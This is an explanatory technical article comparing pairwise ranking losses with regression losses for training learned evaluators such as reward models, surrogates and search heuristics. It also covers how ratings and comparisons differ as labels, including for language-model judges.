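# Pairwise Ranking Losses and Regression Losses for Training Learned Evaluators

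## Learned evaluators and the two ways to train them

A learned evaluator is a model trained to give a candidate solution a single number that reflects its quality. People build evaluators when measuring true quality is slow or expensive. The number can be used to rank candidates, pick one, or guide another process towards better ones.

A program that solves sliding-tile puzzles soon has too many positions to examine, because each position leads to a few others. It uses a search heuristic to estimate how many moves separate a position from the solution, and explores the most promising positions first. A heuristic learned from solved puzzles is a learned evaluator once its estimate is negated, so that positions nearer the solution score higher.

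Synthesising a molecule or running a wind-tunnel test can take days, so chemists and engineers fit a model to the designs they have already tested. They use this model as a surrogate for the experiment to score thousands of untested designs, then test only the top few in the laboratory.

A reward model scores a language model's answers. It is used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2026) describes in three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences, typically by showing people two answers to the same prompt and recording which they like better, and train the reward model on those judgements. Finally, the language model (called the "policy" in reinforcement learning) writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm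 adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of the prompt and answer into one number.

Anyone training one of these evaluators has to decide what counts as an error, which could be a score far from the labelled score or a pair of candidates ranked in the wrong order.

### The two losses

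Suppose a training set holds $n$ candidates. Write $y_i$ for the labelled quality of candidate $i$ and $s_i$ for the evaluator's score. A regression loss penalises the distance between them, and the usual choice is mean squared error (MSE):

$$\text{MSE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-y_i)^2$$

Under mean squared error (MSE), an error of 2 adds four times as much to the loss as an error of 1, whether the score is too high or too low. If the labels are true quality plus Gaussian noise of constant variance, the scores that minimise MSE are also the ones that make the observed labels most probable.

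A pairwise ranking loss has no use for $y_i$ itself, only for a record of which candidate in a pair is better. The standard version also comes from asking which scores make the data most probable, but under a different assumption about where the data come from. This is the Bradley-Terry model of contests, in which every competitor $i$ has a positive strength $\pi_i$ and

$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+\pi_j}.$$

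A competitor twice as strong as its opponent wins two times in three. To turn this into a training loss, Lambert writes each strength as the exponential of an unbounded score, $\pi_i=e^{s_i}$, and divides top and bottom by $e^{s_i}$:

$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}}=\sigma(s_i-s_j)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The chance of winning depends only on the gap between the two scores. A gap of 0 gives a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

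Now take $m$ recorded comparisons, with $w$ the better and $l$ the worse candidate in each. If the outcomes are independent once the scores are fixed, the probability of the whole record is the product of $\sigma(s_w-s_l)$ over all the comparisons. Maximum likelihood means choosing the evaluator's parameters to make that product as large as possible. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum without moving the maximum. Flip the sign, divide by $m$, and the result is a quantity to minimise:

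$$L=-\frac{1}{m}\sum\log\sigma(s_w-s_l)=\frac{1}{m}\sum\log\left(1+e^{-(s_w-s_l)}\right)$$

This is the pairwise logistic loss, and papers print it in either form. Two candidates with equal scores have a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69, and Burges (2010) points out in *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART*, an overview of ranking methods for web search, that training therefore still pushes them apart. The loss is near zero for a correctly ordered pair with a wide gap and roughly equal to the size of the gap for a badly misordered pair. The pairs need not come from human comparisons. In the web-search setting Burges describes, any two pages with different relevance grades for the same query make a pair, and training uses only which grade is higher.

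Adding a constant $c$ to every score leaves $L$ unchanged, because $(s_w+c)-(s_l+c)=s_w-s_l$, so the comparisons cannot determine $c$. In the original notation, this is equivalent to multiplying every strength by a constant, and *Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) fixes that constant by requiring the strengths to sum to 1. Learned evaluators are usually trained on comparisons within groups of competing candidates, such as the answers to one prompt, so a different constant (the group's offset) can be added to each group's scores without changing the loss. The loss therefore gives no reason to conclude that an answer scoring 4 on one prompt is better than an answer scoring 1 on another.

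Data can violate the Bradley-Terry assumption, which is equivalent to assuming that odds multiply along a chain. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces this derivation to the statistician I. J. Good. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, A has to beat C 69% of the time. Bradley checks the model on a taste test of four versions of a product, with 372 comparisons. The fitted strengths imply that version 2 should win about 116 of its 140 comparisons with version 1, and it won 112. Versions 3 and 4 were never compared, but their fitted strengths imply a 62% chance that version 3 would win. In Bradley's experience, the model usually fitted food and consumer data well, and where it failed, one product often had some characteristic that the others lacked.

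That is decent evidence for a handful of products, each with its own fitted strength, but weaker evidence for a neural network, which computes the scores of millions of different texts from one shared set of parameters. Sharing parameters also makes the network useful, because it can score a candidate that nobody has compared with anything.

### Four solutions, two evaluators

A small example shows how much the two losses can differ. Four solutions have true scores of 9, 7, 6 and 2, and two evaluators score them as follows.

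| | True score | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution 1 | 9 | 12 | 8 |
| Solution 2 | 7 | 10 | 6.4 |
| Solution 3 | 6 | 9 | 6.6 |
| Solution 4 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| MSE | | 9 | 0.43 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Mean pairwise logistic loss | | 0.086 | 0.205 |

Each of A's scores is 3 too high, so its mean squared error (MSE) is 9. B's errors are −1, −0.6, 0.6 and 0, which gives an MSE of 0.43, about one twentieth of A's. But B ranks solutions 2 and 3 in the wrong order. The score gap for that pair is −0.2, which gives a loss of $\log(1+e^{0.2})\approx 0.80$, nearly two thirds of B's total over the six pairs. A is clearly the better evaluator by the pairwise loss.

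Whether A or B is better depends on how the scores are used. Someone who keeps only the top solution gets solution 1 from either. If solution 1 is unavailable, B's scores lead to the wrong replacement. Someone who accepts every solution scoring above 8 would accept three using A's scores when only one qualifies, because applying a fixed threshold requires more than the correct order.

Subtracting 3 from all of A's scores makes them equal to the true scores. MSE falls from 9 to 0, while the pairwise loss stays at 0.086. The pairwise loss is above zero even for perfect scores because each label records a win as certain, and the logistic function only approaches certainty as the gap between scores grows. Doubling A's scores cuts the loss to about 0.025 without changing their order. The pairwise loss therefore constrains the scale of the scores but not their offset, and with labels like these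 the scale has little to do with the true differences in quality.

A loss can also depend only on the score gap and still be a regression loss. In *Deep Relative Attributes*, Souri, Noury and Adeli (2015) rank photographs by how strongly they show some attribute. They consider using the squared difference between the score gap and a fixed target as the loss, but reject it because it forces the gap to a specific value and so penalizes an evaluator for separating a pair too well. With a target of 1, A's widest gap (7, for solution 1 over solution 4) would give a loss of 36, compared with 0.001 under the logistic loss.

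### Two meanings of "pairwise"

The term "pairwise" can describe either a loss or a model. With the pairwise logistic loss, the evaluator scores two candidates separately during training, and the loss compares their scores. After training, the evaluator can score a single candidate. A pairwise model takes both candidates as one input and predicts which is better, so it can't score a candidate on its own.

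In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained chat models for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger at Meta, and built two preference models from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The model they call "pointwise" scores each response independently, but they trained it with the pairwise logistic loss above. The model they call "pairwise" encodes both responses together and classifies which is better. They used the pointwise scores to guide reinforcement learning, and both models to estimate win rates when evaluating new versions of the chat models.

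"Pointwise" is ambiguous too. Nie and colleagues use it for a model that takes one candidate as input, whatever the loss, but elsewhere it often means a regression loss, which takes one labelled candidate at a time. A paper reporting that "pairwise beats pointwise" could be comparing losses, architectures, or both, and usually only the formula shows which.

### Where training on comparisons came from

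Ernst Zermelo, a mathematician, proposed the Bradley-Terry model for chess in the late 1920s, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered it in 1952. The Elo ratings of chess players are closely related. Bradley came to the model from taste testing, where there is no natural measuring scale and judges tire when they have to sample many things at once. In one small data set from the 1952 paper, two judges compared roast pork from hogs on three diets. The first diet won 1 of its 10 comparisons with one judge and 7 of 10 with the other. The three diets look nearly alike when the two judges' results are pooled, so a single set of strengths hides the disagreement between the judges.

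Neural networks entered this work in the late 1980s with Tesauro's *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training*, which dealt with backgammon. An earlier network had learned from numerical scores for individual moves. Tesauro objected that scoring was tedious, because someone had to rate every legal move, including the hopeless ones. His larger objection was that experts choose moves rather than think in absolute scores. Each recorded choice gives a comparison between the chosen move and every move the expert passed over.

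However, a network that takes two positions as input can give inconsistent rankings, such as a above b, b above c, and c above a. Tesauro removed the problem by splitting the network into two matching halves, one for each position, with no connections between them until the output. Each half reduces its position to one number, so the rankings are always consistent. Either half can then score a single position on its own, even though the network was built to compare pairs.

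On the largest and hardest category of test positions, the network trained on comparisons matched the expert's move 65% of the time, compared with 58% for the network trained on scores. It also won 64% of its games against Gammontool, a commercial program, up from 59%. We can't attribute all of the improvement to the comparisons, because Tesauro also changed the input from an elaborate hand-designed description of each move to the final board position.

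Burges, Shaked and colleagues (2005) applied the logistic loss to web search in *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*. Their method, RankNet, trains on pairs of pages returned for the same query but scores one page at a time, because evaluating pairs would be too slow for many applications. Their data had up to 1,000 pages per query, and a query with 1,000 pages has almost half a million pairs. They also argued that users see only the order of the results, so fitting particular rank values means solving a harder problem than necessary.

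Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) brought the Bradley-Terry loss to reward learning at scale in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. People watched two clips, each a second or two long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better one. The researchers used the loss to train a reward model on these choices while training a policy on the model's output. Comparisons don't determine the constant offset of the rewards, so the researchers shifted the learned rewards to a mean of zero before using them.

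Christiano and colleagues also ran one of the early direct tests of the two losses. They replaced human judges with the tasks' true reward, using it either to decide which clip was better or to supply each clip's exact total as a target for MSE. On the simulated robots, training on comparisons worked much better, even though the exact totals contain strictly more information. On Atari, neither approach won consistently. They think comparisons probably did better on the robot tasks because reward sizes vary a great deal there, which makes the totals hard to fit. In the Atari games, they had clipped rewards to little more than their sign. The results fit that explanation, but the robot tasks and Atari games also differ in many other ways.

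## Deciding whether order is enough

Whether a wrong offset or a stretched scale counts as an error depends on how the scores will be used, so it makes sense to decide their use before collecting labels. A correct ranking is enough if the scores only serve to compare candidates. But if they are summed, averaged or compared with a fixed threshold, an evaluator that ranks perfectly can still lead to bad decisions.

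### Why picking the best needs only order

Tan, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank*, study the surrogate problem from the laboratory example, where the goal is to find a better design using only the results of past tests. They prove that a surrogate can get every score wrong and still rank the best design first.

Let $f(x)$ be the true score of design $x$ and $s(x)$ the surrogate's score. Suppose $s(x)=\phi(f(x))$, where $\phi$ is strictly increasing, meaning that $\phi(a)<\phi(b)$ exactly when $a<b$. Then, for any two designs $x$ and $x'$, $s(x)>s(x')$ exactly when $f(x)>f(x')$. A design is best when no other design scores higher, so the two functions have exactly the same best designs.

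The same reasoning works for any pair of designs, so the whole sorted list stays the same, including the top $k$. Order is therefore enough for the usual practice in this field, which according to Tan and colleagues is to send the top-scoring designs (128, for example) for evaluation. It is also enough for best-of-N, where a language model writes N answers and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) likewise concludes that a reward model only needs to learn the reward up to an increasing transformation to choose among sampled answers.

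Greedy best-first search also needs only the order of the heuristic values. In *Graph Learning for Numeric Planning* (Chen and Thiébaux, 2024), the search keeps a queue of states. It repeatedly removes the state with the lowest heuristic value (the lowest estimated remaining cost) and adds any new successors to the queue, until it reaches a goal. The search uses the values only to find the lowest one, so if they were all doubled, it would visit the same states in the same sequence.

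The theorem assumes a perfect order over every possible design, which no real surrogate has. But to pick a single winner, the surrogate only has to score the best candidate above the others, and mistakes among the others do no harm. A more practical problem is that the theorem doesn't cover how to find the best design. Many optimizers use gradient ascent, which repeatedly nudges a design in the direction that raises its surrogate score. By the chain rule, $\nabla s=\phi'(f)\,\nabla f$, so transforming the scores keeps the direction of each nudge but changes its length. With a fixed step size, the search can then overshoot or stall. Tan and colleagues adapt the outputs of their ranking model so that gradient ascent works well on it.

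### Two forecasts with the same squared error

If only order matters, squared error can be a poor guide to which evaluator is better. Mandi, Bucarey and colleagues (2022) give a small example in *Decision-Focused Learning*, where a model predicts costs and an optimizer picks the option with the lowest predicted total. They measure regret, the true cost of the chosen option minus the true cost of the best one.

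The paper's example can be thought of as two projects, X and Y, with true costs of 2 and −5 (a negative cost is a gain). The optimizer can choose neither, either or both.

| | True cost | Forecast 1 | Forecast 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X only | 2 | −1 | 5 |
| Y only | −5 | 1 | −11 |
| Both | −3 | 0 | −6 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared error on the two project costs | | 45 | 45 |
| Option chosen | | X only | Y only |
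| Regret | | 7 | 0 |

Each forecast is off by 3 on X and by 6 on Y, so both have a total squared error of $3^2+6^2=45$. But forecast 1 gets both signs wrong, so the optimizer chooses project X and loses 2 when it could have chosen Y and gained 5. Forecast 2 gets both signs right and, although it overstates both magnitudes, keeps all four options in their true order.

Changing the regression target doesn't help distinguish the two forecasts. The squared errors on the four totals add up to 54 for each forecast. Mandi and colleagues also consider regression on gaps, the true differences in cost between the best option and each of the others, which gives 126 for each forecast. Their pairwise ranking loss, with the margin set to zero, penalizes an option only by how much cheaper it looks than the true best, which gives 4 for forecast 1 and 0 for forecast 2.

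This example was constructed to make a point, so it doesn't show how often such cases come up. Accurate regression does get the order right. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, a 2025 paper on reward models, derives an upper bound on misordering that falls as MSE falls. More simply, if every score is within $e$ of the truth, any two candidates whose true scores are more than $2e$ apart will be in the right order. Evaluator B in the earlier example had errors of up to 0.6 and swapped two solutions whose true scores were only 1 apart. Regression is therefore most likely to get the order wrong when the candidates are close in quality, as several answers from the same language model often are.

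### Thresholds and comparisons across groups

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test of whether a kind of training data is good enough for a given use. Training can't distinguish between scoring functions that would have produced the same data, but this doesn't matter if they all lead to the same decision. Comparisons within groups don't determine each group's offset, so any use that depends on the offsets fails the test.

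Order is not enough when a candidate must be accepted or rejected against a fixed threshold. Best-of-N always returns an answer, even if all N are bad. In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, Rho and Lee (2025) wanted a reward model that could reject the whole batch. They let the labeller choose "neither" and fixed the score of that choice at zero, so a positive score means an acceptable answer.

Rho and Lee tested this with a small language model that continued film reviews in a positive tone, using a sentiment classifier as the ground truth. Across 1,000 prompts, the number of unacceptable continuations that the reward model accepted rose from 104 with one candidate per prompt to 210 with the best of 32, even though average true quality improved. A meaningful zero was evidently not enough, because keeping the highest of many scores favours candidates that the evaluator overrates. The threshold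 therefore has to rise with the number of candidates. When they generated the candidates in two batches of 16, with a threshold of about 0.6 after the first batch and 0.75 after the second, false acceptances fell to 63, and average true quality fell only from 0.486 to 0.466. These results may overstate how well the method works, because the simulated labels contained the kind of noise that the reward model assumes.

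Ranking candidates from different groups together also depends on the offsets. Suppose solutions 1 and 2 from the earlier example (true scores 9 and 7) answer one prompt, and solutions 3 and 4 (true scores 6 and 2) answer another. An evaluator could score the first two 1 and −1 and the other two 4 and 0. The gap within each prompt matches the true gap, but in a combined list solution 3 ranks first and solution 2 ranks last. Someone using that list to decide which answers most need human review would start with solution 2, the second-best of the four.

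Comparisons between candidates from different groups would determine the groups' relative offsets. Regression would too, if a label of 7 means the same thing in every group.

### Adding the score to something else

A* search is closely related to greedy best-first search, but it picks the state with the lowest $g+h$, where $g$ is the cost of the path so far and $h$ is the heuristic's estimate of the remaining cost. Ordering states correctly is not enough for this heuristic, because $h$ is added to $g$, which has real units.

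A small map from Chrestien, Edelkamp and colleagues (2023), in *Optimize Planning Heuristics to Rank, not to Estimate Cost-to-Goal*, makes the difference clear. There are two routes from the start to the goal. One goes through P and costs 8 + 3 = 11. The other goes through Q and R and costs 2 + 4 + 4 = 10. Here are the first two states on offer, with exact values of $h$:

| | $g$ | $h$ | $g+h$ | $g+2h$ |
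|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 8 | 3 | 11 | 14 |
| Q | 2 | 8 | 10 | 18 |

Greedy search compares 3 with 8, goes to P and returns the route that costs 11. A* compares 11 with 10, goes to Q and finds the lower-cost route. If we double every value of $h$, greedy search behaves exactly as before, but A* now compares 14 with 18, goes to P and returns the route that costs 11. Doubling preserves the order of the heuristic values but makes $h$ count twice as much relative to $g$.

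A ranking loss can still train a heuristic for A*, as long as it ranks the right quantity. Chrestien and colleagues put the path costs inside the logistic loss. For a state $i$ on the best path and a competing state $j$ in the queue, their loss is

$$\log\left(1+e^{(g_i+h_i)-(g_j+h_j)}\right).$$

The known path costs give the learned $h$ its units. Chrestien and colleagues say that strictly increasing transformations leave the set of solutions to their ranking problem unchanged. This is true for transformations of the sum $g+h$, but not of $h$ alone in A* search, as the doubled heuristic shows.

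They also prove that if every move costs the same, a heuristic that ranks states perfectly for A* also ranks them perfectly for greedy search. States further along the best path have a $g$ at least as high as that of their competitors in the queue, so they can only have a lower $g+h$ if their $h$ is lower. The reverse doesn't hold, and in their experiments, heuristics trained for greedy search behaved "erratically" in A*.

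Adding the same constant to every $h$, including the goal's, does not change which state A* picks. The absolute level matters if the user wants a guarantee that A* returns a lowest-cost path. With the goal's heuristic value set at zero, the standard guarantee requires an "admissible" heuristic, which never overestimates the remaining cost. *Learning Empirically Admissible Neural Heuristics for Combinatorial Search* (2026) describes a network whose predictions were all shifted down by one safety offset to prevent overestimates. The shift preserves the gaps between predictions, including their errors, so A* might have to revisit explored states when it finds lower-cost paths to them. This never happened on the puzzles in that paper.

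### Averaging over uncertain outcomes

Suppose one method always produces solution 3, with a true score of 6, while another produces solution 1 or solution 4 with equal chance. The second method's average true score is (9 + 2)/2 = 5.5, so the first method is better. An evaluator that outputs the cubes of the true scores gives the four solutions 729, 343, 216 and 8. It ranks them perfectly, but it gives the second method an average of 368.5 and the first only 216, which leads to choosing the wrong method.

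The gamble is worth taking when the possible gain is larger than the possible loss. On the true scores, the gain is 3 and the loss is 4. After cubing, the gain is 513 and the loss is 208. Multiplying every score by the same positive constant, or adding the same offset to each, would not have changed the decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* states this standard result in decision theory as the uniqueness of utility "up to positive affine transformation", meaning that only those two changes are allowed.

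The same issue comes up in game-playing programs. Course slides from the University of Washington (2016) contrast minimax search, which assumes the opponent always makes the best reply, with expectimax search, which averages over chance events such as dice rolls. Minimax takes only maximums and minimums, so the order of the values is enough. In the slides' expectimax example, one move leads to a position worth 0 or 40 and another to one worth 20 or 30, so the averages are 20 and 25. Squaring the values preserves their order but changes the averages to 800 and 650, so the program switches moves. Order is also enough for choosing a backgammon move after the dice have landed, as Tesauro's network did, but looking past the next roll requires averaging.

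Comparisons can reveal the score gaps that averaging needs, but only if how often judges make mistakes depends on the size of those gaps. A judge who always picks the better solution gives the same answers whether the true scores are 9, 7, 6 and 2 or their cubes. Skalse and colleagues show that noisy judges can be more informative. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, judges make more mistakes when two candidates are close, so the win rates reveal the gaps up to a common multiplier. But this result assumes unlimited data, with each pair compared many times, and mistakes that follow the logistic curve exactly. A data set with one judgement per pair provides far less data than this. The unknown multiplier is harmless for averaging, but it would matter in A*, as the doubled heuristic did. Training a policy on an evaluator's scores also involves averaging, because the algorithm tries to raise the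 expected score over the answers the policy might write.

### What each use needs

Regression is an option in every row below, because accurate scores on a common scale also give the order and the gaps. The case for a pairwise loss is strongest in the first two rows, where regression trains the model on details that the application doesn't need.

| Use | What the scores must get right | Which loss supplies it |
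|---|---|---|
| Sorting, top-k selection or best-of-N within a group | Order within the group | Either; the pairwise loss trains for it directly |
| Greedy best-first search | Order among the states of one problem | Either; the pairwise loss trains for it directly |
| Ranking candidates from several groups together | Order across groups | Regression with labels on a common scale; pairwise if enough comparisons link the groups |
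| Averaging over uncertain outcomes within a group | Relative sizes of the gaps | Regression; pairwise only if win rates reflect the gaps |
| A* search | Gaps in units of path cost, plus absolute level if the path must be the cheapest | Regression on the remaining cost; pairwise with path costs in the loss, for the gaps only |
| Accepting or rejecting against a fixed threshold | Absolute level | Regression; pairwise only with an anchor, such as a "neither" label |

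## Collecting labels: ratings or comparisons

When an evaluator only needs to rank candidates, either loss can work, and the choice often depends on which labels people can supply accurately and cheaply. A labeller can rate each candidate on a scale or pick the better of two. A rating can carry more information, since a scale from 0 to 100 allows 101 answers and a comparison allows two, but how much of that information is usable depends on how noisy the ratings are and how long they take.

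### Seven tasks, labelled both ways

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested both kinds of label on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. For each of seven tasks, they randomly assigned 100 participants to rate or compare items. Raters typed a number for each item, such as the distance between two cities. The others saw the items in pairs and picked the one with the larger value. To measure both groups' errors the same way, the researchers turned the ratings into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive ratings was higher, and counted a tie as half an error.

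| Task | Error, comparing | Error, rating | Median time, comparing | Median time, rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
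| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Taglines and search results have no right answer, so "error" there means how often participants disagreed with each other.

Comparisons produced fewer errors than ratings on every task, but the advantage varied a lot. On city distances, the ratings put 46% of pairs in the wrong order, close to the 50% expected by chance. Someone who can't estimate miles can still tell which of two journeys is longer. On taglines, the difference was only two percentage points.

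Comparing was also 27% to 73% faster than rating. These times are for a whole task, though, and participants probably give fewer answers when they see items in pairs. If the sixteen distances made eight pairs, a comparison took about 10 seconds and a rating about 19, so comparing saved a smaller percentage of time per answer than per task.

These results are consistent with the data-processing inequality, a theorem from information theory that no processing of a data set can add information about the quantity of interest. The theorem implies that comparisons made by sorting ratings can't be better data than the ratings themselves, but it doesn't cover comparisons that people make directly. A person who compares two distances doesn't have to estimate both and subtract, and Shah and colleagues argue that people judge differently when they compare, with different errors. Comparisons also cancel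 any habit that affects both candidates alike, such as a tendency to score everything high.

### How much noise each kind of label can afford

A comparison still carries at most one bit, so it has to be less noisy than a rating to be worth as much. Shah and colleagues analyzed this tradeoff. In their setup, a rating of candidate $i$ is its true quality $q_i$ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma_r$. For comparisons they used Thurstone's model, which is similar to Bradley-Terry but has a Gaussian curve in place of the logistic one. The judge perceives $q_i-q_j$ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and reports which candidate seems better. The $m$ labels are spread evenly over the $n$ candidates for ratings, or over all the pairs for comparisons. The qualities average zero, because comparisons can't determine the offset, and each is within $B$ of zero.

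The theorem concerns the mean squared error per candidate that the best possible estimator achieves in the worst case. Given enough labels, this error is

$$E_{\text{ratings}}=\frac{n\sigma_r^2}{m}$$

for ratings, and for comparisons it lies between two bounds:

$$0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{n\sigma_c^2}{m}\;\le\;E_{\text{comparisons}}\;\le\;\frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{n\sigma_c^2}{m},\qquad \kappa=\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{2B}{\sigma_c}\right)\left(1-\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{2B}{\sigma_c}\right)\right)$$

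Here $\Phi$ is the Gaussian cumulative distribution function. The formula for ratings is the usual one for an average, because each candidate gets $m/n$ ratings and averaging them divides the noise variance by $m/n$.

Both results depend on the ratio of candidates to labels, $n/m$, in the same way. Both errors therefore shrink at the same rate as labels accumulate, and collecting more labels doesn't change which kind gives the smaller error. The choice depends on the two noise levels and on $\kappa$, which reflects the spread of quality. Here $\kappa$ is the probability that a candidate of quality $B$ beats one of quality $-B$, times the probability that it loses. This product is close to 1/4 when all the candidates are nearly equal, and approaches zero as the spread grows.

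The constants are far too loose to locate the break-even point. Even at $\kappa=1/4$, the two bounds for comparisons are 0.0002 and 80 times $n\sigma_c^2/m$, a factor of 400,000 apart. A follow-up by Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, proves the same scaling for a family of models that includes Bradley-Terry, again up to unspecified constants. The practical advice in the 2014 paper is to collect a few pilot labels of each kind for candidates of known quality and estimate the noise from those. If a comparison takes half as long as a rating, the same budget also buys twice as many comparisons, which halves their error.

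Shah and colleagues tested on three of their tasks whether the noise levels predicted which kind of label would work better. They repeatedly drew five raters and five comparers at random and estimated all the quantities from each group's labels. On city distances, where ratings were much noisier, comparisons gave about half the squared error (0.168 against 0.330, with all values rescaled to run from −1 to 1). On spelling mistakes, where both kinds of label were poor, ratings gave slightly lower error (0.350 against 0.358), but comparisons still gave the better ranking. Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, was 0.277 for comparisons and 0.129 for ratings.

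### Lopsided pairs and missing links

Comparisons are less informative when candidates vary widely in quality, because the better candidate in a lopsided pair nearly always wins. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a score gap of 5 gives the better candidate a 99.3% chance of winning, and a gap of 8 gives 99.97%. With either gap, the better candidate would most likely win ten comparisons out of ten, so the results wouldn't show which gap was larger.

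For a pair that judges compare $k$ times, the variance of the estimated gap is roughly $1/(k\,p(1-p))$, where $p$ is the probability that the better candidate wins. Since $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for an even pair and about 0.0067 at a gap of 5, the lopsided pair needs nearly 40 times as many comparisons for the same precision. Ratings avoid this problem in the model above because their noise doesn't depend on the other candidates. Shah and colleagues' 2015 paper shows that the worst-case error of comparisons is unbounded unless the spread of quality is limited. This matters only when estimating the size of the gap, since a couple of wins are enough to establish the order of a lopsided pair.

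The comparisons also have to link all the candidates, directly or through other candidates. If the candidates fall into two sets with no comparisons between them, each set has its own offset, just as separate groups do, and the labels can't determine how the two sets' scores relate. Shah and colleagues left the age-guessing task out of the test with five workers because it had this defect. A neural network will still score both sets, but their relative level then comes from its shared parameters and can't be checked against any label.

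### Both kinds of label for the same answers

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) collected both ratings and comparisons for the same pairs of language model answers. Annotators rated each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness and several other qualities, then said which answer was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They could reject both answers as invalid, but they could not declare a tie, because Wang and colleagues wanted them to look closely at small differences. Three to five people labelled most pairs.

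In 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, the annotators still showed a consistent preference. A five-point scale evidently misses differences that people can see, although some of these preferences may reflect verbosity or other qualities that were rated separately. Overall, the preferences had a correlation of 0.90 with the differences in helpfulness ratings. The annotators had just rated both answers when they stated a preference, which may have made the two kinds of label agree more.

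Annotators did not agree very well on the preferences at first, with a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.489. This measure is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and it penalizes large disagreements more heavily. Wang and colleagues then kept the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where even those were far apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. Dropping another 22% of samples, whose average preference rounded to zero, raised it to 0.878, compared with 0.791 for the helpfulness ratings.

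Keeping the most similar labels automatically raises agreement, so 0.489 better estimates how often two people will agree on a new pair. The filtering also removes close comparisons, which are common when one language model writes all the candidates.

In early experiments by Wang and colleagues, Bradley-Terry models performed poorly when trained on preferences derived from ratings, although collecting only ratings would save money. They suspect that people who rate answers one at a time have different expectations from people who compare them. Derived labels also miss any preference between answers with equal ratings.

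Comparisons did less well in a study of machine translation. For *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler asked 16 students to rate 800 translations of German sentences on a five-point scale, and 14 others to compare the same translations in 400 pairs. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 again means perfect agreement.

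| | Ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between people, raw | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| After standardizing each person's ratings | 0.28 | – |
| After also dropping inconsistent people | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Agreement with oneself on repeated items | 0.40 | 0.51 |

The raw ratings and comparisons were equally unreliable. Ratings can be standardized by subtracting each person's average rating and dividing by their standard deviation, which corrects for harsh and lenient raters. Comparisons don't need this correction because a rater's leniency affects both items and cancels out. The students were somewhat more consistent with themselves when comparing, but with so few participants this difference could be chance. They disagreed with each other most about pairs of similar translations that both contained errors.

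Kreutzer and colleagues also trained evaluators on these labels. The one trained on ratings with MSE had a rank correlation of 0.22 with a standard measure of translation quality, and the one trained on comparisons with a Bradley-Terry loss had 0.13. Both were weak, with only 800 translations to learn from. The gap between them was slightly wider when the students' labels were replaced with ones computed from reference translations, so noise in the human labels can't be the whole explanation for it.

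The two sets of results are compatible. Ratings did worst in the Mechanical Turk experiments when people had to produce a number in unfamiliar units. The translation raters instead chose from five labelled options, from "very bad" to "very good", and each rated many items, so the researchers could correct for individual habits. Researchers can't make that correction with a stream of ratings from casual users. An earlier attempt to learn from 148,000 star ratings by users of an online shop had failed, and Kreutzer and colleagues blamed unreliable ratings.

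### Language models as judges

Many developers now get their labels from a language model, and its errors differ from those of people. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested four open models from the Llama and Qwen families as judges. After a judge had assessed a pair of answers, another model rewrote the losing answer to be more assertive, long-winded or flattering, without changing its content. The judge then assessed the pair again. Its preference flipped in about 35% of cases when it compared the two answers directly, and in about 9% when it scored each answer separately from 1 to 7.

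They also gave the judges answers that followed a set of formatting instructions equally well and differed only in style. Judges comparing the answers directly declared a tie at most 7% of the time, although the prompt allowed ties, while judges scoring them separately gave identical scores in 85% to 93% of cases. A judge that gives most answers the same score is hard to sway but might also miss real differences. In a further test, one answer broke some of the instructions, and separate scoring still identified the better answer. It continued to do so after the researchers made the worse answer more assertive, while the accuracy of direct comparisons fell sharply.

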